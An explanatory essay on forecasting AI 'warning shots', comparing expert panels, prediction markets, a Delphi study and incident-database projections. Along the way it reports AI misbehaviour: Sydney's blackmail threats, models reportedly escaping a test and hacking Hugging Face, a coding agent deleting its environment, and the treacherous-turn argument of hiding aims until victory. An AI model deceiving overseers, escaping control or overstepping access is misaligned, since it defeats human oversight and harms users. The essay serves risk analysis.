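# Forecasting AI warning shots and preparing for them

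## What an AI warning shot is and what a forecast of one must specify

An AI warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk from artificial intelligence credible to people able to act on it. The phrase comes from soldiers and police, who sometimes fire past a person to make them stop. It caught on in AI policy because many researchers and officials expect governments to take the largest risks seriously only after something has visibly gone wrong. Some of them hope such an event would lead to a halt to developing the most capable ("frontier") models, some hope for regulation or better defences, and some mainly worry that governments will overreact.

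A well-known early candidate came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot inside its Bing search engine, built with technology from the AI developer OpenAI. In long conversations the chatbot took on a persona called Sydney, and its replies included declarations of love, pleas for freedom and threats to blackmail users. A newsletter issue, *Bing’s threats are a warning shot*, rejected the idea that this was just a bug, since a leading technology company had released a powerful system without knowing how it would respond. A post on a forum for AI safety researchers, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, raised a narrower worry, that failures of this kind might be harder to train out of larger models. ("Misaligned" means that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.)

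Microsoft gave a much more mundane explanation. Jordi Ribas, its vice-president for search and AI, wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2023) that very long sessions can "confuse" the model and produce a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft then limited the length of chats. IT Brew, in *Bing's off-the-rails Sydney chatbot shows limits of language models* (2023), interpreted the same transcripts as a warning about the business risk of hastily adding generative AI to a product.

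### What counts as a warning

In the loosest sense, an AI warning shot is anything that makes extreme AI risk vivid, including a laboratory result. Some researchers count a simulated racing boat that collected points, which its designers had rewarded, instead of finishing the race. A much stricter definition requires real-world damage, and some people who use it require deaths or millions of dollars in losses. Others define a warning shot by its cause, as a public display of misalignment that does not threaten human survival. That definition includes Bing's chatbot Sydney, which caused no comparable damage, but excludes a terrorist getting an obedient model to help with a pathogen.

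Much of this disagreement is about who needs the warning. A researcher who already worries about badly specified rewards can learn something from a toy boat, but a legislator probably can't. Defining a warning shot by its effect on people able to act, with no minimum level of harm, covers both cases. Damage then needs a separate term, so a *harm event* is an incident that passes a stated threshold of deaths or financial loss, whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

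The pseudonymous essayist Gwern raises a problem for any definition that depends on an audience. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If something terrible had happened, people would call it a disaster, so a warning shot has to be an oddity or a *near miss*, an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. People can draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. Some take the nuclear close calls of the Cold War as evidence that the world was lucky, and others as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Someone who promises to take AI deception seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern adds that early failures will tend to look silly, because a system too weak to do damage is usually too weak to frighten anyone. Developers patch the fault and the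 public gets used to it, as happened with the chatbot Sydney, which became a meme.

Most of this seems right, and it makes forecasting harder, since a forecaster must predict how people will interpret an incident as well as what AI systems will do. But Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots is too strong. Observers do sometimes treat an incident as a warning, as two analysts at the think tank CNAS did in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), after OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

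Committing to criteria before an incident also avoids the circularity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) complains that people often dismiss early misbehaviour as "glitches", and proposes five severity levels for loss of control over AI systems, written down in advance. The step from level three to level four depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Someone still has to judge that, but it is harder to change the criteria afterwards.

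An incident could persuade many officials individually and still fail to prompt action if each of them thinks the others are unmoved. This follows from the view in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, which draws on a psychology experiment. Students alone in a room with signs of a fire acted 75% of the time, but in company people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, yet people respond to it readily because it makes reacting socially safe.

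A *risk awareness moment* is a point in time after which concern about extreme AI risk, among the people who matter for a given decision, is high enough to make drastic measures possible, though not certain. The term avoids some of the disagreement over which events count as warning shots, because it refers to the change in opinion, whatever the cause. A warning shot such as a system failure could bring about that change, but so could a book or a gradual shift in conversation. Company executives might reach this moment while voters do not, which could be enough for an agreement between developers but not for a law. A forecaster could reasonably expect a risk awareness moment by 2030 and still doubt that any single incident will produce it.

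### Why some writers expected no warning at all

Some early writers on AI risk thought there would be no warning shots. If capability jumps suddenly, AI systems go from harmless to unstoppable without passing through a stage where they are strong enough to cause alarm but weak enough to fail.

A separate argument does not depend on a jump in capability. If a system has aims its developers would reject, and understands its situation well enough to know that they would correct it if they found out, its best course while it is weak is to cooperate. It would keep cooperating as it improved, and turn on its developers only when it expected to win. This pattern is known as the *treacherous turn*. Good behaviour in tests would then be very weak evidence of safety, because a safe system and a patient unsafe one would both behave well.

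*Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* extends the argument to many systems. If the deployed systems are very similar and share a hidden flaw, they could coordinate and defect together, leaving no isolated early failure to learn from. One respondent agrees that a sudden jump would mean fewer warnings, but denies that similarity between systems produces a jump. The respondent argues that the usual reasons to doubt that one system will suddenly leap ahead apply equally to a population of systems.

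Other replies, about as speculative as the arguments they answer, start from how companies now build AI. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a system that waits risks losing its aims in the next round of training, or being overtaken by a rival with different ones. That gives it a reason to act early, even with a low chance of success. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one that is very good at hacking might misjudge some other part of a plan and get caught.

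The incident record provides stronger evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists 24 incidents drawn from public material. METR believes that most of them occurred during real use, and it left out evaluations designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. So the prediction that nothing would look wrong beforehand has held up poorly, at least for present systems. The list doesn't rule out a weaker form of the concealment argument, because it can include only behaviour that somebody caught.

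Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier development, now answer "maybe" to the title question of *Will there be warning shots?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 companion website to their book. They list many signs that have already appeared and describe the world's reaction as a shrug. They reserve their firmest claim for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." In their view, any disaster that leaves people able to learn from it would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could dispute its lesson. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, AI companies might argue for building better AI faster as a defence. The disagreement is now largely about how people will interpret visible incidents rather than whether any will happen.

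### The chain from event to response

A forecast can separate these questions by treating the path from incident to policy as a chain of five links:

- **E**: the event happens before a stated deadline.
- **N**: people able to act notice it.
- **A**: they attribute it to AI, meaning that they establish, or come to believe, that AI materially caused it.
- **O**: a policy window opens for the larger risk. A policy window is a short period in which, in the political scientist John Kingdon's scheme, a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.
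- **R**: a response follows.

The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(E, N, A, O, R) = P(E) × P(N | E) × P(A | E, N) × P(O | E, N, A) × P(R | E, N, A, O)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after P(E) is a *conditional forecast*, a probability that assumes the earlier links have held. When one link holds, the others tend to be more likely to hold too, because a severe incident is easier to notice and harder to explain away. A forecaster who estimates each link in isolation and multiplies the results will therefore usually underestimate the overall probability.

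People may not notice a warning shot when it happens. Fortune's coverage of Sydney pointed to a complaint on a Microsoft site, apparently from November 2022, that seems to describe the same behaviour three months before the public heard of it. In the Hugging Face case, according to CNAS, OpenAI apparently did not know what its models had done until about a week later. Secrecy can make the delay much longer. In spring 2026 the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the account became public only in September. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" comes from a source who spoke to CNN.

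Attribution can fail even when an incident is widely known. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report on a failure at Amazon's cloud service in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let an AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and that it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, and its statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* specified misconfigured access controls, "not AI". Both accounts could be true, because somebody may have given the tool too much access, which the tool may then have used.

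A warning shot can convince developers of the danger and still not slow them down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a game-theoretic model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A warning shot raises the players' estimate of how bad a disaster would be, but coming second is still worth almost nothing, so the pressure to deploy first hardly changes. The pressure can even increase, because a developer that trusts itself more than its rival to deploy safely has more reason to hurry when it expects a worse disaster. In the model, a warning shot helps only if it changes the payoffs, for example by prompting regulators to impose liability. That result depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption, and real developers have other things to lose.

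The table works through the chain for two imaginary events. Every number in it is invented.

| Link | An AI coding agent takes down a large cloud service for 12 hours | An AI system running hospital equipment kills at least ten patients |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens by the deadline | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| People able to act notice it | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| They attribute it to AI | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| A policy window opens | 0.15 | 0.60 |
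| A response follows | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Whole chain** | **0.022** | **0.023** |

The outage is eight times as likely as the hospital deaths, but the two are about equally likely to lead to a response. The outage becomes a warning shot when people who accept that AI caused it also come to believe in a larger risk, which happens somewhere between attribution and the policy window. Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives a 29% chance that the outage reaches attribution and a 4% chance that it reaches the policy window. The outage therefore has an 80% chance of happening and a 4% to 29% chance of being a warning shot.

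*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, reviews several incidents that could have alarmed Washington but mostly did not. In one, an attacker used commercial AI models between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The essay tentatively suggests that the July Hugging Face breach alarmed Washington when the others had not because the AI companies themselves told the public it mattered. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only a handful of cases, and the essay notes that the Hugging Face breach was also technically more serious.

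Repeated warning shots make the chance of a response harder to calculate. In summer 2026 a user of the forum LessWrong, lc, predicted in *lc's Shortform* so many warning shots that people would get tired of them. On the invented numbers, an outage that has already happened has a 2.7% chance of leading to a response, so ten independent outages would give about a 24% chance of at least one response. But the outages would not be independent. Officials who ignore one might be more likely to ignore the next, or the tenth might finally persuade them. A commenter in the same thread warned that this weariness could itself prevent a convincing warning shot, and that officials who have never heard the case for larger risks may regulate cybersecurity but not address loss of control.

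The chain also helps to locate *leverage points*, the decisions, institutions or moments at which prior preparation could change how people detect, understand or respond to an incident. Because the probabilities are multiplied, the links with the lowest probabilities have the most room to raise the product. In the outage example, the probability of noticing is already 0.90, so perfect detection would increase the overall probability by only a ninth. Raising attribution from 0.40 to 0.80, perhaps through an independent investigator with access to the company's logs, would increase it from 2.2% to 4.3%. Someone who fears overreaction can use the same calculation, but would want an investigator who also clears AI when it was not to blame.

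A forecast of a warning shot needs a precise question. "Will there be an AI warning shot by 2028?" is too vague, because people may not agree on the answer even in hindsight, as the Sydney case shows. A usable question needs *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding whether the forecast event happened. They must specify the kind of system, the threshold of harm, the deadline and which sources can establish that AI caused the harm. For example, whether Amazon's outages count as AI-caused could depend on whether the rules rely on company statements or accept press reports. The criteria must also specify whose reaction counts and what response is required, such as a vote in a named legislature.

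Forecasters usually start from a *base rate*, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined population and period. For AI incidents, the count depends heavily on who discloses them. Of the 24 public incidents on METR's list, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. That share probably reflects Anthropic's reporting more than its models.

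*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Checking calibration takes many resolved questions, and there are few about the later links of the chain. Small errors also compound, so a forecaster who sets the probability of each of the five links a fifth too high gets a product about two and a half times the correct value.

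## What expert panels and prediction platforms forecast

The main published forecasts cover only whether a harm event happens by a given date, not what follows it. One of the most useful comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey project of the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from a panel of 339 experts chosen from industry, academia and other fields. FRI also surveys superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. The project started with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

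### LEAP's forecast of a harm event

In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The public's figure was 35%.

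The threshold for deaths is much lower than the financial one. If each death counts as $10 million, as in one prediction market, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, or 0.5% of the $100 billion financial threshold. An AI error that crashed a large passenger plane would probably count, but an outage that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would not. LEAP's forecast also leaves out warning shots like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which alarmed officials in Washington but came nowhere near either threshold.

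Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. None of these requires an AI system to pursue aims its makers did not intend. So even if a harm event happens when the panel expects it, officials could respond by debating maintenance, cybersecurity or the laws of war and pay little attention to loss of control.

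A deadline of 2050 is too distant for most preparation, but FRI also asked when the event would happen if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. These are conditional forecasts, and multiplying them by the experts' 62% gives rough unconditional ones:

P(harm event by 2031) ≈ 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

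P(harm event by 2035) ≈ 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31

The superforecasters' 70% gives about 18% and 35%.

The products are only approximate because 62% and 25% are both medians, and the two middle answers may come from different people. Suppose the panel had three members, with these invented answers:

| Forecaster | Event happens by 2050 | It comes by 2031, if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
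| B | 62% | 10% | 6.2% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| **Median** | **62%** | **25%** | **7.5%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 15.5%, about twice the median of the individual products. With other answers, the result could be too low instead. When FRI calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI, it avoided this problem by calculating each respondent's ratio first and then taking the median.

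On these rough figures, the yearly risk hardly rises over time. If each deadline means the end of the year, the experts' answers imply a risk of about 3% a year through 2031, 5% a year from 2032 to 2035, and 4% a year after that. This fits the panel's expectation of fairly slow AI progress in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050, under a definition that includes outperforming a 90th-percentile professional. Someone who expects faster progress has reason to raise the early figures.

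The ninth wave asked about cybercrime losses, governments restricting a model's release, and AI-related disasters in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a disaster at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1% and 5%. Some respondents doubted that deaths would reach this scale because they expected warning events to trigger protective rules first. These respondents assumed that warning shots would work, so their forecasts are a poor guide to how bad things would get if warnings failed.

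### Metaculus and Manifold

Anyone can post forecasts on Metaculus, which scores people for accuracy, and on Manifold, where traders bet play money. Metaculus has two questions about AI malfunction that differ only in their thresholds. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction...* requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars. Its companion question requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. An event counts for either question only if an AI system behaved unexpectedly. It doesn't count if the system only did what a criminal told it to, or if people caused the disaster by failing to supervise the system.

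In autumn 2025, Metaculus showed 80% for the smaller question (141 forecasters) and 40% for the larger one (41 forecasters). Both had risen within about a year, the smaller from 75% in January 2025 (135 forecasters) and the larger from 25% in December 2024 (36 forecasters). The autumn figures come from the list of related questions beside a resolved question about AI cyberattacks, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country...* by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023).

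Forty-one people is a small group, and the two answers look odd together. If both are right, half of the futures with an event past the smaller threshold also have one past the larger. Small disasters usually far outnumber large ones, so that fraction should probably be lower. The people who chose to answer the question about the larger threshold may just be more worried than the others.

Manifold's closest equivalent is *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths and $1 billion are the same threshold, and the losses must come from a single incident that follows directly from an AI system's decisions, actions or output. On 30 October 2025, the market had 71 traders and put the probability at 25% by the end of 2026, 54% by the end of 2028 and 71% by the end of 2030. The 2026 figure had fallen from 34% in July, while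 the 2030 figure was unchanged.

A smaller Manifold market, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident...*, is closer to what many AI safety researchers fear. As of 9 May 2026, its 26 traders gave a 25% chance that such an incident would do more than $100 million of damage during the year. The rules count any system that evades human oversight, acts against its developers' intentions or behaves autonomously in harmful ways, if the damage is directly attributable to that behaviour. These rules are broad enough that an ordinary software fault in a trading system might qualify.

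### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, researchers ask experts the same questions several times and show them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds so they can reconsider. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, with three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed every round. Some were invited and others volunteered. The experts included staff of the Korean and UK AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

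The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations take cost-effective steps. The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

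| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
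| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

According to MIT FutureTech, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts in the survey had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities" such as deception, weapons design and hacking, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks were next at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, both estimates fell to 12%.

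If the eighteen risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way because they did not ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

Most harmful warning shots would fall in the substantial or severe levels, whose probabilities the paper shows as charts. Its printed averages still allow a rough calculation. Dangerous capabilities had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. If that score is the average level, weighted by the points, then the 78.5 points outside the catastrophic level had an average of

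(3.49 − 5 × 0.215) ÷ 0.785 ≈ 3.08

which is slightly above "substantial". Any points on the two lowest levels pull this average down, and only points on "severe" can pull it above three. For it to reach 3.08, substantial and severe harm must together have had at least 42 of the 100 points. They could have had as many as 78. On this reading the panel thought harm in the middle range was at least about twice as likely as catastrophe.

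But that range, from a single casualty to a million deaths, is too wide to be much use for forecasting warning shots. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths falls in the middle of the substantial level. The calculation doesn't distinguish an accident that barely makes the news from one that dominates politics for years.

### Can these forecasts all be right?

The table sets the main forecasts side by side. The LEAP figures are the approximate products calculated above.

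| Forecast | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | One AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | 16% |
| LEAP experts | The same | 2035 | 31% |
| Metaculus, smaller question | One AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 80% |
| Metaculus, larger question | One AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 40% |
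| Manifold | One incident that AI directly causes, with 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses | End of 2030 | 71% |
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent intangible harm | 2030 | 21.5% |

Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a very loose test, since an estimate of 21.5% would count as consistent with any forecast above about 2%.

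A stricter test compares the Delphi study with LEAP. The two use the same financial threshold, but LEAP's death threshold is 20,000 times lower. If a Delphi catastrophe had to be a single event with deaths or financial losses above the stated threshold, it would also count as a LEAP harm event, so it could not be more likely. Yet the Delphi panel gave 21.5% to one of its 24 risks, while LEAP's experts gave about 16% to harm events from any AI cause, even with the lower death threshold and a slightly later deadline. The 95% confidence interval around the Delphi figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap.

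Some of the gap arises because the 21.5% assumes that nobody adds safeguards, whereas LEAP's forecasters could allow for new ones. The Delphi panel's 12%, which assumes pragmatic mitigations, is arguably the better comparison. It is below LEAP's 16%, but the two forecasts are consistent only if about three-quarters of LEAP's harm events by 2031 are catastrophes from this one risk.

Experts in the Delphi study could also count harms that have no death toll or dollar value. A total surveillance state or a worldwide collapse of democracy is catastrophic on their scale, but would satisfy LEAP's question only if it also killed 50 people or cost $100 billion. This difference probably matters a lot for power centralisation, which had an 18.0% chance of catastrophe, and for false information, at 12.8%. It should matter less for weapons and cyberattacks, whose obvious catastrophes are physical or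 financial, yet their chance of catastrophe was almost as high as that for dangerous capabilities.

Slow losses may be more important. The survey asked only how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, so the harm need not happen all at once, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the study's catastrophic outcome as "an event". One expert wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep the impact of biased AI models below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years. Saeri and colleagues had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot tests because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage annually. Losses that accumulate this way are poor candidates for warning shots because no single event would draw attention to them.

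The meaning of a prediction market can also depend on whether its rules add up small harms. A Manifold market on whether people will blame AI for 1,000 deaths by 2035 stood at 73% in February 2026, though only six people had traded. Under its rules, deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars count toward the total over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of LEAP's harm events would be large enough to count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. LEAP's 16% would then imply a less than 2% chance of a catastrophic event from any AI cause. The Delphi panel gave 12% to dangerous capabilities alone, even with mitigations, so intangible or cumulative harm would have to account for more than 10 percentage points of that figure. That is possible, but it seems like too much to attribute to the wording alone.

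The choice of panel probably explains part of the remaining difference. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated the fields they know best. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar and FRI, domain experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing about a tenth of humanity or more by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.01%. This pattern doesn't seem to hold for smaller harms, because in LEAP's ninth wave the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts.

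The method of averaging could matter as much as the choice of people. LEAP's figures are medians, while the Delphi figures are means, and a worried minority can raise a mean substantially. If a quarter of the Delphi experts had said 65% and the rest 7%, the mean would be 21.5% and the median 7%. In 2024, six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people within ten years, and their answers ranged from 1% to 40%. The group published a geometric average of 9.7%. The median of the same six answers is 13%, and the ordinary mean is 17%.

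The answer format may also have affected the forecasts. An expert with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, which is suspiciously close to the highest figures. The panel as a whole did not split its points evenly, since its mean severity was 3.49 and an even split would give 3.0. But unsure experts could still have moved their answers toward an even split.

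The disagreement between LEAP and the platforms is harder to explain, because all their questions are about single events with measurable harm. Different thresholds can explain some of it. A $5 billion outage with no deaths would count on Metaculus and Manifold but not for LEAP, so the platforms' 80% and 71% could be compatible with LEAP's 16% if forecasters expect many such events.

This explanation does not work for the larger Metaculus question, because anything that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion also passes LEAP's threshold. LEAP also counts deliberate misuse as well as malfunction. LEAP's event should therefore be more likely, but the Metaculus forecasters gave theirs 40% and LEAP's experts gave about 16%. Even if LEAP's "by 2031" means the start of that year, a simple interpolation gives only about 19% by the end of 2031.

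Perhaps Metaculus forecasters accept a looser causal link between AI and the damage, or expect AI to improve faster. LEAP's figure probably deserves more weight because it is newer and FRI chose the panel, whereas the 41 Metaculus forecasters picked the question themselves. But someone who trusts those 41 people should put the chance of LEAP's broader harm event at 40% or more by the end of 2031, and rewording the questions would not bring that down to 16%.

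## Estimating likelihood from recorded incidents

Forecasters can also count past AI incidents, estimate how fast the count is growing and project it forward. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident forecasting as established in other safety-critical fields, but the analysis of AI incidents as at an early stage. Much of the difficulty in forecasting from past AI incidents comes from the data.

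### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, lists alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors sent in articles they came across.

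The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated alternative. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and everything else. The system adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to show up as a separate event, so the system can count a story several times if it stays in the news.

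Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly count stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. At that average rate, it would record about 3,900 a year, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

Totals for past years keep changing too. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gave 346 incidents for 2025, sixteen fewer than Stanford HAI. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added a case that a local television station had reported in October 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate cameras to monitor his estranged wife.

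Counting incidents by date of entry gives a higher figure. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, publishes regular roundups of new entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), which covers August to October 2025, starts at incident 1153, and *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covers May to July 2026, ends at incident 1618. Editors therefore added 466 incidents in twelve months, some of them several years old.

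### Projecting the count to 2030

In January 2026, *AI incident forecasting* presented a statistical model of the AI Incident Database that had won first place among more than 35 entries at a forecasting hackathon. The team first added up incidents by year and by type of risk. They then fitted a *Poisson regression*, a standard method for counting events that happen independently. In simplified form, with t for the year:

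log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

The last term is zero until 2021 and increases afterwards, so the count can grow at one rate before 2021 and a faster rate since. Because the left side is a logarithm, each growth rate multiplies the count by a fixed factor every year. The team gave recent years extra weight and added a step that stops the forecast from falling.

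A logistic regression then divides each year's total among seven types of risk. It estimates the probability that an incident belongs to each type, so the shares add up to 100%. Types that have recently surged get extra weight.

To estimate the uncertainty, the team ran many simulations that randomly varied growth, yearly noise and each incident type's share of the total, and took the middle 90% of the results as a prediction interval. For 2030, the interval runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 recorded incidents, with a median of 1,902. The median forecasts by type include 691 incidents of malicious use, 419 of misinformation and 206 in which AI systems failed or proved unsafe.

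The team summarised this as 6 to 11 times more recorded incidents a year by 2030. But that range compares 2030 with the total of 215 in the team's table for 2024. The increase is about 4 to 8 times when measured from their median forecast of 302 for 2025, and between 3.5 and 7 times when measured from the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI counted for that year.

The team also backtested the model by forecasting years whose outcomes were already known. For each year from 2022 to 2024, they trained the model only on earlier years and compared its prediction with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years scaled up by recent growth.

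| Year | Recorded incidents | Model | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | Within about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 |

The baseline was closer than the model in both 2022 and 2023. The model had the lower average error, 15.7 incidents against 26.4, only because the baseline was far too low in 2024, when the count jumped. Another simple rule would have done about as well as the model that year. Multiplying the 2023 total by the growth from 2022 to 2023 gives 149 × 149/98 ≈ 227, which is 12 too high, while the model was 11 too low.

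The backtest is even weaker evidence for the prediction intervals, because the team adjusted their width until all three years fell inside. The 2030 interval also looks too narrow, since forecasts further ahead should be more uncertain. If "relative width" has its usual meaning, the one-year-ahead intervals were on average about 1.7 times as wide as the count, but the 2030 interval is only two-thirds as wide as its median.

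An earlier forecast, in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), applied *exponential smoothing* to the OECD's monthly data, giving recent months more weight than older ones. Incidents could pass 2,500 a month by 2030 in its worst case, while strong regulation brings them below current levels in its best case. The data end in October 2024, just before the OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models for sorting events. The OECD has been relabelling older entries to match, but any comparison of this forecast with later counts will still partly reflect the change in software.

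### From a rate to a probability

For preparation, the chance of at least one severe event is usually more useful than an annual count. If events happen independently and Λ is the number expected over a period, then:

P(at least one event) = 1 − exp(−Λ)

We can see why by dividing the period into n short slices, each with a Λ/n chance of an event. The chance of no events in the whole period is then (1 − Λ/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−Λ) as the slices get shorter.

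Take an invented severe event with a rate of one in ten years. At a constant rate, the expected number over five years is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. Now suppose the rate starts at 0.1 a year and grows by half each year. The expected number becomes

0.1 + 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.338 + 0.506 ≈ 1.32

and the chance of at least one event rises to about 73%. The hackathon model's median forecasts grow by about 44% a year, which is close to this example. So it matters a great deal whether severe events grow in line with the total count.

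Uncertainty about the rate also changes the five-year chance. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18 a year, the average is still 0.1, but the five-year chance is the average of 10% and 59%, or about 34%, rather than 39%.

The formula can also turn a probability into a rate. The LEAP experts' estimate of a roughly 16% chance of a harm event by the end of 2031 corresponds to a constant rate of about one event every 30 years.

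### Why small incidents say little about large ones

The number of recorded incidents depends partly on how hard people look for them. After noticing reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press and added a cluster of older cases. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harms happen.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how much people use AI and how often each use causes harm. They tried to separate these factors for conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share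 fell from 60% to a third.

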